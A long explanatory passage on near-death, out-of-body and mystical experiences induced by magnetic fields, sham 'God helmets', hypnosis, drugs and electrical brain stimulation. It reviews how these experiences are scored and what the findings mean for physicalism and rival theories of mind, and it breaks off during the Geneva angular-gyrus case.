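# Near-death and mystical experiences induced by brain stimulation and drugs, and what they show about physicalism

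## The experiences, how they are measured, and the theories of mind at stake

Near-death and mystical experiences are short, vivid episodes that many people afterwards treat as a glimpse of something real. Most happen spontaneously, for example during a cardiac arrest or on a walk in the hills. But clinicians, experimenters and drug users have also induced similar experiences by passing electric current through the brain, by giving or taking drugs such as psilocybin and ketamine, and by briefly depriving the brain of blood. Some researchers have claimed that weak magnetic fields can also induce them.

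Many people take these results as support for physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. They reason that if a change in the brain is enough to bring on the feeling of leaving one's body, or of being one with everything, then the brain presumably produces such experiences. Others accept the experimental results but reject the conclusion. The dispute depends partly on how closely induced experiences match spontaneous ones, and that depends on how researchers describe and score them.

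### What people report

The psychiatrist Raymond Moody popularized the term "near-death experience" (NDE) in his 1975 book *Life After Life*. He listed 15 elements that recurred in the accounts he collected, including peace, a tunnel, a bright light and the sense of leaving the body, but cautioned that no single element appeared in every account. Among survivors of cardiac arrest, 10 to 23% report an NDE, compared with about 3% of people after traumatic brain injury (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, 2025). Some NDEs are frightening.

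Researchers have never agreed on a definition of near-death experiences (NDEs). Greyson (2023), in *Researchers' and Experiencers' Descriptions of Near-Death Experiences*, asked 100 researchers and 100 people who had had an NDE to describe the phenomenon in a sentence or two. Both groups named mystical or transcendent features most often (64 researchers and 65 experiencers), and both often named out-of-body experiences (45 and 35). But 77 of the researchers mentioned the physical circumstances, usually nearness to death, compared with only 26 of the experiencers.

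That difference matters for induced experiences. If danger is part of the definition, nothing that happens to a healthy volunteer in a laboratory can be an NDE, but if content alone counts, an experience during a faint can qualify. Researchers usually compromise by defining an NDE as a vivid experience reported after real or apparent danger of death, often with peace, light, leaving the body and meeting others, and calling the same content without the danger "near-death-like". A definition can also assume a theory. Mays and Mays (2024) define NDEs by the separation of consciousness from the physical body, which rules out a brain-based explanation before anyone examines a case.

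An out-of-body experience (OBE) is the narrower experience of being located outside one's body, usually with the impression of seeing it from there. It is a common part of NDEs, but it also occurs alone and in people who are in no danger.

A mystical experience is a brief experience of unity that seems to reveal a deep truth and is hard to put into words. The standard starting point is a set of four marks that the psychologist William James proposed in his lectures on religious experience, whose text is in the Gifford Archives' *Lectures XVI and XVII*:

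- Ineffability: the person says that words cannot convey it.
- Noetic quality: it feels like knowledge, an insight into how things are, and keeps some of that authority afterwards.
- Transiency: it seldom lasts more than half an hour, or an hour or two at most.
- Passivity: once it has begun, the person's own will seems suspended.

James considered the first two marks enough to call a state mystical, and the last two only usual. His test was broad, and he counted the states that nitrous oxide and ether bring on, including his own. Drug-induced cases have therefore belonged to the category almost from the start of its modern study.

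The philosopher Walter Stace, writing in 1960, was stricter and treated unity as central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* explains his distinction between extrovertive experiences, in which the senses still work and the person perceives the world as one, and introvertive experiences, in which sensory content drops away. Stace did allow for borderline cases. In a passage quoted in *nonduality and mysticism*, on the website Deconstructing Yourself, he grants that many experiences lack unity but have other mystical characteristics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes visions, voices and OBEs from mystical experience because in all of them the subject still encounters a separate object.

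By that standard a typical NDE is a mixture. Meeting a dead relative is a vision and floating above the bed is an OBE, but the peace, the timelessness and the sense of understanding everything are what mystics describe. To measure the overlap, Greyson (2014), in *Congruence Between Near-Death and Mystical Experience*, gave a mysticism questionnaire to 326 people who had come close to death. Of the 292 who had had an NDE, 66% scored in the mystical range. None of the other 34 did. He then removed the NDE questions that duplicated mystical ones and ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The analysis produced two groups, one mystical and one near-death. A question about entering an unearthly world belonged to both, and the question about separation from the body fell short of the threshold for either. His participants had all contacted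 him on their own initiative, on average 34 years after the event, so the 66% is a poor estimate for NDEs in general. The partial overlap is easier to trust because it fits the content of the accounts.

### From a report to a score

Most studies of NDEs rely on the Greyson scale, which the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson published in 1983 after cutting a list of 80 commonly reported features down to 16 questions. The University of Virginia's *NDE Scale* (2018) gives them in full. Four questions concern thought, four emotion, four apparently paranormal events and four apparently transcendental ones. Each has three possible answers, worth 0, 1 or 2 points, so totals run from 0 to 32. For example, the question about leaving the body gives 1 point for losing awareness of it and 2 for clearly existing outside it.

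A total of 7 or more counts as an NDE. This cutoff is one standard deviation below 15, the average for people who have had NDEs. It includes most acknowledged cases, as a screening tool should, but it was calculated without comparing NDEs to drug states, dreams or meditation.

In one invented case, a woman's heart stops during surgery. Afterwards she says that she left her body, that a light of unearthly origin surrounded her, that she saw her dead grandmother, and that something sent her back against her will. She answers "no" to every other question. In another, a healthy man takes psilocybin at home and lies on the sofa listening to music. Time loses all meaning for him, he feels incredible peace and joy, and he feels one with the world.

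| Question on the Greyson scale | Woman in surgery | Man on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Time stopped or lost all meaning | 0 | 2 |
| Incredible peace | 0 | 2 |
| Incredible joy | 0 | 2 |
| United with the world | 0 | 2 |
| Light of other-worldly origin | 2 | 0 |
| Left the body and existed outside it | 2 | 0 |
| Saw deceased or religious spirits | 2 | 0 |
| Barrier, or sent back against one's will | 2 | 0 |
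| Remaining eight questions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both pass with the same score, though they have no positive answers in common. The man was never in danger, but no question on the scale concerns danger. His four answers are all among the five that Greyson himself classes as characteristic of mystical experience (unity, timelessness, sudden understanding, peace and joy). Those five can yield 10 points, so a purely mystical experience can qualify as an NDE even if the person sees no light, doesn't leave the body and meets no dead relatives. Mild answers can also be enough. Time a little slower, thoughts a little faster, relief, happiness, an unusually bright light, sharper senses and lost awareness of the body add up to exactly 7, the cut-off. When an experiment reports that its volunteers passed, it therefore helps to know which questions gave them their points.

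Some people score above the scale's cut-off for an NDE but deny having had one. Greyson (2005) sees little clinical sense in overruling them, but for research he labels them "false negative" deniers.

Martial, Simon and colleagues, a group based in Liège, were dissatisfied with the Greyson scale and wrote a replacement, described in *The Near-Death Experience Content (NDE-C) scale*. They first tested the old scale on 403 people and found that five of its 16 questions did not group as Greyson had proposed. It also had no question on negative emotion, although about 14% of NDEs are "nightmarish" or "hellish". The new scale has 20 statements, each rated from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 80. It drops joy as a near-duplicate of peace and adds statements on fear or void, a gateway such as a tunnel, the feeling of being dead, the return, and ineffability. They set the cut-off at 27 as before, by subtracting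 the standard deviation (17) from the average score (44) of 161 people who said they had had an NDE. Ten of those people reached the cut-off on the Greyson scale but not on the new one.

The same team also gave the NDE-C to people with other unusual experiences. Fifty-one drug users, rating their most intense episode, averaged 30, which is above the cut-off, so by total score alone the average intense drug experience in that sample was an NDE. But seven of the individual statements distinguished NDEs from drug, meditation and trance experiences: the light, the OBE, leaving the earthly world, the border, the return, the feeling of dying and the gateway. When the researchers used the answers to sort people statistically into groups, only 4% of the drug experiences were classified as NDEs, though only 44% of the real NDEs were too, so the sorting was far from accurate. No statement distinguished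 NDEs in life-threatening situations from near-death-like experiences during fainting, anxiety or falling asleep.

Researchers disagree about which of the two scales is better. A recent study applied Rasch analysis to answers from more than 700 experiencers. This method checks whether the questions form a single ordering, from features that nearly everyone reports to features found only in the most intense experiences, and whether each higher answer reflects more of the thing measured. According to UVA Health's *Scientists Aim to Improve How We Understand Near-Death Experiences*, the response categories were faulty in both scales, perhaps because experiencers have trouble telling degrees of intensity apart, and the statements new to the NDE-C did not consistently fit the ordering. The researchers recommend keeping the original scale. Greyson was one of them, but he also co-authored the NDE-C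 paper, so he had a stake in both scales. In their 2025 review, Martial and colleagues still call the NDE-C the most robust scale available.

Drug studies usually measure mystical experiences with the Mystical Experience Questionnaire (MEQ). According to *The Psychedelic Debriefing in Alcohol Dependence Treatment*, it derives from a questionnaire that Walter Pahnke developed in the 1960s for psychedelic sessions, which drew on Stace's account of mysticism. The current version has 30 items: 15 on unity, insight and sacredness, six on positive mood, six on the loss of time and space, and three on ineffability. In the scoring described in *Intensity of Mystical Experiences Occasioned by 5-MeO-DMT*, people rate each item from 0 to 5, and a "complete" mystical experience requires at least 60% of the maximum on each of the four parts. Someone who scores exactly 60% on every part therefore has a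 complete mystical experience with 90 points out of 150, while someone with 143 points does not if they score only 8 of 15 on ineffability.

A larger worry is that the MEQ's developers validated it almost entirely on psychedelic users. *Autonomic indicators of self-transcendence* reports that when researchers later applied it to mystical experiences without drugs, the items did not group in the same way. A high score after psilocybin therefore shows that the session had the features Stace listed, but it is weaker evidence that the session was the same kind of event as a monk's or a hillwalker's mystical experience. The MEQ is also poor at distinguishing mystical experiences from NDEs. Its correlation with the NDE-C was 0.76, practically the same as the Greyson scale's correlation with the NDE-C (0.77).

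Each of these instruments also discards a lot of detail. In *Quantifying representational mismatch between narratives and structured reports in near-death experiences*, Pulido, Gómez and colleagues used language software to extract NDE features from 149 written accounts and compared them with the same people's questionnaire answers. Agreement was about 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An account could contain passages of plain worry even when its writer rated it as positive overall.

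### Five theories of mind and what each predicts

Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014), in *The Near-Death Experience Argument Against Physicalism*, call physicalism the default position among current views. For a physicalist, an experience either is a physical process or depends wholly on physical processes. Stimulating the relevant part of the brain should therefore change experience, and experience should never change without a physical change.

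Interactionist dualism holds that a non-physical mind and the brain act on each other. An interactionist therefore expects electrical stimulation of the cortex to alter experience, as a pinprick does, so such effects do not refute the view. Unlike physicalism, the view allows for a mind that goes on having experiences while the brain is not functioning, and some writers on NDEs believe this happens in cardiac arrest.

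Property dualists accept only one kind of substance, but they hold that conscious experience is a non-physical property linked to brain states by laws, roughly as physical laws link a mass to its gravitational pull. Under these laws, the same brain state always brings the same experience, so property dualists and physicalists predict the same experience from any given brain stimulation or drug dose.

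According to idealism, everything is mental, and brains and electrodes are appearances within mind or of mind. Brain stimulation is then one mental process acting on another, so an idealist has no reason to expect it to leave experience unchanged.

According to the transmission theory, which William James proposed in 1898, the brain transmits, limits or filters consciousness rather than producing it. If so, interfering with the brain should change experience. Some defenders make the bolder prediction that reducing brain activity should sometimes make experience richer.

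So all five theories predict that stimulating a person's brain will change what they experience, and observing such a change cannot decide between them. That would take evidence about something more specific, such as whether rich experience ever occurs when the brain is doing nothing that could support it.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about induced experience often conflate three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether intervening on the brain can cause an NDE or a mystical experience. The second is whether the brain alone caused a particular spontaneous case. The third is whether consciousness itself is physical.

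Electric current applied to the visual cortex can make a person see a flash of light when there is none. This shows that the brain can produce the experience without any light, but it doesn't show whether the flash someone saw last night was lightning. Even a complete list of which flashes came from lightning and which from electrodes would not settle the separate question of whether seeing a flash is a physical process, because the brain is involved in both cases.

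Experiments can show what the brain can do, provided that they include a sham condition (the same procedure with no current or field) or a placebo, and that the experience they induce matches the one at issue. Explaining a particular spontaneous case requires records of what the person's brain was doing and some way of dating the experience. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer point out that an experience that seems to have taken place during a cardiac arrest may have taken place earlier or later, while the brain was still working or after it had recovered. Physicalism about consciousness in general could be true even if nobody had ever induced a mystical experience, and dualism could be true even if a failing brain produced every NDE on record.

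Both sides sometimes treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. Some physicalists draw conclusions about the nature of mind directly from the fact that an experience can be induced. Some of their opponents, as Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer show, conclude from a few cases without a known physical explanation that not everything is physical. Whether an experience is veridical, meaning accurate about something really there, is a separate question. In *Mysticism and Philosophy*, Stace assumed that every event in space and time has natural causes and still thought it worth asking whether mystics perceive anything real.

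## Weak magnetic fields and the "God helmet"

In the best-known attempt to induce a religious experience in a laboratory, Michael Persinger, a psychologist at Laurentian University, had blindfolded volunteers sit in a soundproof room wearing a helmet fitted with small magnetic coils. The tabloids called it the "God helmet". Persinger reported that about 80% of the volunteers felt the presence of another being. If the coils caused this, a magnetic field far weaker than a fridge magnet's can produce an experience that many people take for a visit from a god or a spirit. Otherwise, some other part of the procedure produced the reports.

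### The apparatus and the procedure

*Validating New Technologies to Treat Depression* (Persinger and Murphy, 2016) describes the equipment as a modified snowmobile helmet with four pairs of coils, made from ordinary electronic relays, in its sides at the level of the temporal lobes (the parts of the brain behind the temples). A computer sends current through one pair at a time, switching to the next every half second, so that a weak field of 0.1 to 5 microtesla passes through the head from side to side.

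A standard session lasts about an hour. The experimenters tell the volunteer to relax, observe passively and expect subtle experiences. For the first 30 minutes the field repeats a pattern that slows from 26 to 8 cycles per second and is slightly stronger on the right side. The volunteer then answers 20 questions in dim light with the helmet still on. After putting the blindfold back on, the volunteer sits through 30 minutes of a second pattern, a burst of about one second every three or four seconds at equal strength on both sides, and then answers the same 20 questions. Persinger modelled the patterns on the electrical activity of neurons and thought they mattered more than the field's strength. He found that simple sine and square waves had little or no effect, and that the effect weakened if each point in the pattern lasted less than 2 or more than 4 milliseconds.

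The 80% figure is the share of more than 500 people tested over 30 years who answered "yes" to a question about sensing a presence. Some took it for a dead relative or a religious figure. Most of the roughly 40 atheists among them reported both a presence and an OBE, but attributed the experience to their own brains. The figure alone is no evidence that the magnetic field has an effect, because the wearers were also sitting in silence and darkness, in a laboratory known for this research, waiting for something to happen. Judging the field's effect requires knowing how many people answer "yes" when it is off.

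Persinger and Healey (2002), in *Experimental facilitation of the sensed presence*, made that comparison with 48 men and women at a university. One group had the field mainly over the right side of the head, one mainly over the left, one equally over both, and one had a sham field. After 20 minutes in opaque goggles in a very quiet room, the "right" and "equal" groups reported more presences, fears and odd smells than the "left" and sham groups did. This is the best evidence for the helmet, because someone who merely expects an effect has no obvious way to tell a left-sided field from a right-sided one. But each group had only about a dozen people.

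Persinger's blinding was also weaker than "double-blind" suggests. Persinger and Murphy write that the students who ran their sessions may have known whether a volunteer was getting a field, but not which kind. So comparisons with the sham may not have been double-blind, though comparisons between kinds of field were.

### Why a weak field should have any effect

Persinger thought that the everyday sense of self depends mainly on language, and therefore on the left hemisphere. In an interview for Atlas Obscura's *The Controversial Device That Might Make You Feel the Presence*, he called the sensed presence "the right hemispheric equivalent to the left hemispheric sense of self". On this theory, when activity in the right temporal lobe mixes with activity in the left, the person briefly becomes aware of this second self and mistakes it for someone else. Their culture and beliefs then determine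 who they think it is. The two halves of a session are based on this theory. The first field is meant to activate the right side, and the second is meant to help that activity combine with activity on the left.

His interest began with a meditation teacher who felt God appear beside her during a brain recording in the laboratory. At that moment the electrodes picked up 10 to 20 seconds of seizure-like activity over her right temporal lobe.

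Aaen-Stockdale (2012), in *Neuroscience for the soul*, objects that the theory depends on old reports of unusual religiosity in people with temporal lobe epilepsy. Larger and more recent studies found religious experiences in only 1 to 2.3% of patients, while estimates for the general population run from 20 to 60%. Persinger and Murphy answer that their theory concerns the experience of feeling a being's presence, not religiosity, which is a matter of belief and behaviour. They also report that, from about five minutes into the session, activity in the left and right temporal lobes was more closely coordinated in volunteers who later felt a presence. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the magnets caused the experience, since the same pattern might appear if expectation had caused it.

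A more basic difficulty is that the helmet's field is so weak. In ordinary transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil against the scalp produces a pulse of around 1.5 tesla, which induces enough electric current in the cortex to make neurons fire. The helmet's field is about a million times weaker. Persinger and Murphy give the same ratio, but say that their device does not work by inducing current. They compare TMS to kicking a door open and the helmet to turning a key in the lock, arguing that a field with the right pattern needs very little force.

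Persinger and Murphy also calculate that a one-microtesla field filling the brain contains at least 100 times the energy they attribute to a conscious perception. They put that energy at about 10⁻¹² joules each second, based on ten million neurons firing ten times a second at about 10⁻²⁰ joules per impulse. But the Earth's own field, at roughly 50 microtesla, stores some 2,500 times more energy in everyone's head than the one-microtesla field would, and nobody senses a presence because of it. Persinger and Murphy could reply that the Earth's field is nearly steady while theirs carries a pattern. The energy calculation would then add nothing to their case, which would depend on showing that the pattern has an effect. They cite pain relief in rats and altered calcium channels in cultured cells. If those results hold, weak fields can affect living tissue, but this falls far short of showing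 that they can produce a felt presence.

Aaen-Stockdale also claims that the field is too weak to get through the skull, but Persinger and Murphy have the better argument on this point. They measured the field passing through wood more than twice as thick as a skull, and bone barely blocks magnetic fields. Their measurement doesn't show whether the field has any effect on the brain, which is the more important question.

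### The Swedish experiment and the dispute over it

Granqvist, Fredrikson and colleagues (2005), in *Sensed presence and mystical experiences are predicted by suggestibility*, made the first attempt to replicate Persinger's results independently. They tested 89 people in a double-blind experiment with a sham-field control group, measuring the sensed presences, mystical experiences and bodily sensations that Persinger had reported. They also measured three characteristics that they took as indicators of suggestibility: absorption (a tendency to become immersed in what one perceives or imagines), signs of unusual temporal lobe activity, and a "new age" lifestyle.

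The magnetic field had no detectable effect on any of them, either in the whole group or among the most suggestible people. The three characteristics did predict who reported experiences. With 89 people, the study could have missed a slight effect, but Persinger had claimed a larger one.

The Swedish team's press announcement, *Magnetism does not cause paranormal experiences* (2004), describes the equipment as identical to that of the earlier research. Persinger and Koren disputed the replication in *A response to Granqvist et al* (2005), and Persinger and Murphy later set out the objections at length. Both sides agree that the equipment came from Persinger's laboratory. But according to Persinger and Murphy, it was a prototype of another device, which the Swedes had requested for a brain-scanning study, and the computer and software distorted the timing of the magnetic pattern. This objection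 is serious if timing matters as much as Persinger believed. But it also leaves his claim without an independent test, because it implies that the Swedish experiment never tested it.

They also argue that the treatment never reached the Swedish participants, since both the field and sham groups had questionnaire scores like those of Persinger's own sham groups. This argument is weaker, because a treatment that reached the participants but had no effect would have given the same scores.

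They have a stronger case when they complain that Granqvist's team never measured suggestibility directly. Absorption and a new age lifestyle are at best indirect signs of it. Persinger's group used a clinical test of hypnotic responsiveness and found that adjusting for the scores did not significantly change the field's effect. This is evidence against the Swedish team's explanation of the earlier results, but not against its finding that the field had no effect.

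Larsson, Larhammar and colleagues (2005) stood by the Swedish team's conclusion in *Reply to M.A. Persinger and S. A. Koren's response*. Granqvist and Larsson (2006) returned to the same data in *Contribution of religiousness in the prediction and interpretation of mystical experiences*. They treated the null result as established and asked why a minority of participants had still reported mystical experiences. More religious participants had more religious mystical experiences, but not more non-religious ones. Granqvist and Larsson suggest that questions about religion, followed by sensory deprivation, had made these participants think of religious ideas.

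### Other attempts to replicate the effect

French and colleagues (2009), in *The 'Haunt' project*, built a "haunted" room in London with magnetic fields based on Persinger's, and with infrasound (sound too low to hear). Some visitors reported odd sensations but, according to Aaen-Stockdale, the reports were again correlated with suggestibility. He also describes an American test of a device that is related to the helmet and sold by Murphy, Persinger's co-author. Mathew Gendle and a colleague found that people's emotional state did not differ significantly whether the device was on or off.

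Persinger and Murphy reject both results. They say the London team converted the pattern with an audio editor, a method Murphy had found ineffective until he added a proprietary step. They also say the American team measured the wrong things.

They cite two replications from outside their laboratory. One, by a Canadian researcher, was still unpublished when they wrote, and it combined magnetic fields with pulsed light, so its results cannot be attributed to the fields alone. The other, which they call a partial replication, is a Brazilian study by Tinoca and Ortiz (2014). It placed a custom-built device over the temporal lobes and found differences in the emotional tone of what people said, whereas the original claim concerned how many people feel a presence. If the Swedish null result does not count because the equipment differed from the Koren helmet, it is hard to see why a positive result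 from a custom-built device should. Maij, van Elk and Schjoedt (2017), in *The role of alcohol in expectancy-driven mystical experiences*, instead list the Brazilian study among experiments that induce unusual experiences by suggestion.

Even Psi Encyclopedia's *Michael A Persinger*, a sympathetic account on the Society for Psychical Research's website, describes later attempts at replication as mostly negative, with one exception that it does not name.

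Persinger also had explanations for individual failures. The biologist Richard Dawkins tried the helmet for a BBC documentary and reported feeling only pleasantly relaxed in total darkness. According to Aaen-Stockdale, Persinger replied that Dawkins's temporal lobes were not sensitive enough. Persinger and Murphy add that the film crew's hot lights and long delays had spoiled the session, and that the dizziness and twitching legs Dawkins mentioned were the first stages of a sensed presence. Persinger's group also reported in *Increased feelings of the sensed presence and increased geomagnetic activity* (2005) that, among 39 people, sensed presences were moderately correlated with disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. Any of these factors might be real, but together they can explain away almost any failure, which makes the claim very hard to test.

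Pérez Marcos, in the philosophy journal *Estudios Filosóficos*, concludes that Persinger's experiments did not establish his theory, although many people cite them as if they had. This seems right. In a convincing test, researchers with no stake in the result would use the original helmet and check the timing of its fields. No one at the laboratory would know which participants were receiving the sham stimulation.

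Opponents of physicalism have also used the helmet. Kastrup (2012), who denies that the brain produces consciousness, cites it in *Hacking the brain* next to a case in which strong electrical stimulation seemed to suppress part of the cortex and the patient had an OBE. But if the coils have no effect on the brain, the helmet is no evidence that either stimulating or suppressing the brain causes such experiences. Persinger also did not derive physicalism from his results. He and Murphy assume that brain activity produces all experience, and infer that imitating the right activity should produce the feeling of a presence.

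### The helmet with the magnets off

While the magnetic claim was losing support, psychologists of religion began using the device to induce experiences through expectation. It looks scientific and is famous, so people who put it on expect something extraordinary. Andersen, Schjødt and colleagues (2014), in *Mystical experience in the lab*, used it this way with random weak fields. Taboada Warmerdam (2023), in *Unveiling the Mystical Nature of the Placebo God Helmet*, reports that almost half of the participants in that study sensed a presence and 78% had some unusual experience, including one who saw planets fly past.

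Maij, van Elk and Schjoedt used no magnetic field at all. At Lowlands, a large Dutch music festival, they advertised a session called "Tripping with the God Helmet". The helmet was a metallic-coloured skate helmet wired to a fake control box with a flickering light. To make the setup convincing, the researchers screened people for epilepsy, showed them a video about the helmet's powers, attached electrodes that recorded nothing, and put a vomit bowl on every table. Participants sat blindfolded for 15 minutes, listening to white noise, and clicked a mouse whenever they felt something extraordinary.

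Of 199 people who started, 193 finished. They most often reported weak bodily sensations such as itches and tingling, but some reported floating, out-of-body experiences, voices or an unseen force that moved them. One said that the desk shook and a dark figure whispered in their ear. Another wept after talking with a dark circle whose voice was like their own.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected alcohol to make people more susceptible. It did not, but few participants had drunk much, and some thought it unwise to combine alcohol with brain stimulation. People who considered themselves spiritual reported more frequent and more intense experiences. But all the predictors together explained only about 10% of the variation in intensity, and the link between spirituality and frequency disappeared in a second analysis of the 130 people who had also answered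 a follow-up questionnaire.

The festival study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of sitting blindfolded with white noise, which can bring on strange sensations by itself. *Getting absorbed in experimentally induced extraordinary experiences* (Maij and van Elk, 2018) compared the same people in sensory deprivation with and without the helmet. They had more extraordinary experiences when wearing it, and those who scored high on absorption had more frequent and more intense experiences. In another experiment, which Maij, van Elk and Schjoedt mention briefly, van Elk told some visitors to a psychic fair that they were trying a "sound helmet" and others that they were trying a "visual helmet". The first group more often heard things, and the second more often saw things. So suggestion seems to affect what people experience, as well as whether they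 experience anything.

The simplest way to manipulate expectation, telling participants whether the sham helmet is on, doesn't always work, though. In *An EEG Study on the Effects of Induced Spiritual Experiences*, van Elk (2014) found that this made no difference to participants' reports, which were linked instead to their belief in the helmet. Taboada Warmerdam found the same link in Leiden, where 79 people lay under an inactive helmet for 45 minutes. Those who believed that it had stimulated their brain averaged 86 on a mysticism questionnaire, against 59 for the sceptics. But she asked about belief a month later, and some people may have decided that the helmet was a fake because they had felt nothing, so the correlation can't show whether the belief or the experience came first. The comparison with and without the helmet is better evidence that expectation is a cause.

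### How close these experiences come to mystical ones

Researchers who use the sham helmet disagree about the quality of the experiences it produces. Andersen and colleagues say their participants' experiences had "a high degree of authenticity" and found that these still affected memory and interpretation three months later. Taboada Warmerdam is more doubtful. In her study, 67 of the 79 participants had some kind of unusual experience, but they ranked it as less intense than their previous mystical experiences. They described it as stronger than daydreaming and rather like falling asleep. Even the believers' average score of 86 is below the questionnaire's midpoint, which is 96 if the score is the sum of 32 answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

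Part of the disagreement is over what counts as mystical. Taboada Warmerdam notes that Andersen's team asked about "unusual" experiences and counted any perception as mystical if the person placed it in a religious or spiritual framework. Most helmet experiences don't meet the stricter definition, which requires unity and a sense of deep truth. Her sample should also have been favourable, since 70% had taken psychedelics and all but five said they had had mystical experiences.

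It is also possible that some participants felt little and told the experimenters what they seemed to want to hear. Maij and his colleagues think the reports are too detailed for that. Taboada Warmerdam replies that anyone can describe an ordinary dream in detail and make it sound extraordinary through their choice of words. Some exaggeration seems likely, but it would have to be very widespread to explain everything, including the festival-goer who wept.

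The usual explanation of the rest is predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when the input doesn't match them. A blindfold and white noise remove most of the input that would correct a prediction, while the suggestion supplies a strong one. Maij, interviewed by Dolan (2018) in *Fake 'God Helmet' can elicit extraordinary experiences*, gives the example of the random sensations that the body always produces and people normally ignore. In the dark, with a helmet on, some people notice a tingle or a change in heartbeat and interpret it as the experience they were promised. He adds that only a minority have striking experiences such as a felt presence or an OBE.

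### Reviving a near-death experience under hypnosis

Hypnosis uses suggestion without any device. For *Neurophenomenology of near-death experience memory in hypnotic recall*, Martial, Mensen and colleagues (2019) recruited five people who had had a pleasant NDE, in some cases decades earlier. Each recalled both the NDE and another happy event from the same period of life, once in a normal state and once under hypnosis, while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

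When they recalled the NDE in a normal state, none of the five reached the cut-off of 7 on the Greyson scale, and none reported an out-of-body experience. Under hypnosis, all five reported one, along with definite peace. The three highly hypnotizable participants passed the cut-off, and the other two scored 6. All five also felt more absorbed under hypnosis and rated that recall as closer to the original event.

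The two features that every participant reported under hypnosis, peace and the OBE, were the ones the researchers had chosen to focus on, and together they are worth four points on the scale. All five participants were recalling an NDE of their own, so the study shows that hypnosis can revive an NDE, but not that it can create one. An earlier hypnosis experiment by Facco and colleagues, which Martial's team describes, did produce OBEs in highly hypnotizable people who had never had an OBE or an NDE.

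The EEG results are harder to interpret. Participants had stronger alpha waves (a rhythm of about ten cycles per second) at the front and back of the head when they recalled the NDE than when they recalled the other happy event. But this also happened without hypnosis, and there were only five participants. Nobody recorded their brain activity during the original NDEs, so the results also can't show what their brains were doing then.

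Suggestion can therefore cause OBEs and a felt presence in some people without any magnetic field. How much it contributes to spontaneous cases is less clear. People who have a cardiac arrest have rarely just been primed by an instructional video, though many have heard of the tunnel and the light. Suggestion is more directly relevant to induced experiences, because volunteers who know they may receive an electric current or a psychedelic drug also have expectations. Even people given a placebo in drug trials sometimes report unusual experiences.

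## Electric current in the brain and the feeling of leaving the body

In direct electrical stimulation, doctors pass current through electrodes inside the skull, so it clearly affects the brain, whereas Persinger's critics could doubt that his magnets did. A few patients have responded by saying that they had left their body, and one saw herself from above. These cases are the most direct experimental evidence that a change in the brain can bring on an out-of-body experience (OBE).

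### Why awake patients have electrodes in their brains

Nearly all of these patients have epilepsy that drugs don't control. Before removing the tissue where the seizures start, a surgeon has to find it and learn what the surrounding cortex does. The medical team therefore implants electrodes and, with the patient awake, passes current between neighbouring contacts. The brain has no pain receptors, so the patient can calmly describe what happens. The team puts the electrodes where the patient's treatment requires them, so researchers get plenty of data from some regions and hardly any from others.

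*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Stanford University's medical centre. A typical trial sends 50 pulses a second through brain tissue for one or two seconds, at 2 to 10 milliamperes (mA). The patient reports any change, staff note movements and facial expressions, and a camera records the session. Later, at least two people who don't know the study's hypotheses check how the examiner classified the response.

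To guard against suggestion, the staff include sham trials, repeat the real ones and vary the strength of the current. The Stanford researchers accept a response only if it returns when they stimulate the same site again, grows with the current, and doesn't occur in sham trials. They also discard anything a patient reports during a seizure or an after-discharge (a burst of abnormal activity that outlasts the current), because such activity can spread and cause experiences that have little to do with the site under the electrode.

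### Penfield's two patients

In the mid-20th century, the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who later defended dualism, stimulated the cortex of many awake patients. Two of them reported something like an out-of-body experience when he stimulated the right temporal lobe or the cortex next to it. Blanke and Thut (2006), in *Inducing out-of-body experiences*, reexamined his descriptions and found both cases less convincing than they are reputed to be.

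The first patient, V.F., exclaimed "Oh God! I am leaving my body". Penfield recorded little else about the experience, so nobody knows whether V.F. saw his body, where he seemed to be, or whether the same current would have had the same effect twice. The electrode was deep in the fold above the temporal lobe, inside the area where his seizures began and where surgeons had operated before. The current also set off a seizure. V.F. noticed an unpleasant taste, began to swallow and became confused, and he spoke of leaving his body during this phase. The report wouldn't meet the Stanford criteria. Current applied one centimetre further back made him feel that he was standing up or spinning, much as he did at the start of his usual seizures.

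The second patient, G.A., said she felt queer and asked "Am I here?" She felt as if she were floating away and her left arm were moving. Penfield could reproduce these feelings at four sites. But she didn't describe seeing anything from outside her body, and Blanke and Thut class her experience more as an illusion of movement than as an OBE. Parts of her right hemisphere had also wasted away, so her cortex may have been organized unusually.

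### A view from the ceiling

The subject became famous through the case of a 43-year-old woman whom doctors in Geneva were assessing for epilepsy surgery. In *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions*, Blanke, Ortigue and colleagues (2002) reported that current at one site, the right angular gyrus, repeatedly gave her an out-of-body experience (OBE). The angular gyrus is a fold of cortex in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The TPJ combines sight, touch and balance into a sense of where the body is.

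The doctors began with a weak current of 2 to 2.5 mA, which gave the patient only sensations of balance and movement. HealthDay's *Out-of-Body Experiences Really Are In Your Head* describes these as falling through the air or sinking into the bed. When the doctors applied 3.5 mA for two seconds, she felt that she was just under the ceiling, almost touching it with her back, and looking down at her body lying still on the bed. The feeling lasted as long as the current did, and further stimulation at the same strength brought it back. She was surprised and intrigued, as she had never had an out-of-body experience before.

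She told the doctors, "I only see my legs and lower trunk," according to Skepticality's *The Trigger of Brain Stimulation*. Someone lying in bed can see those same parts by glancing down. Some of what she saw from the ceiling may therefore have been ordinary sight that her brain assigned to the wrong position.

The effect of the stimulation depended on where she looked. She had the OBE when looking straight ahead at nothing in particular. When the doctors asked her to look at her outstretched arms or legs and applied 4 to 4.5 mA, the limbs seemed to get shorter. If they were bent, they seemed to move. With her eyes closed, she had neither the OBE nor the impression of shrinking limbs, but felt as if her upper body was moving towards her legs.

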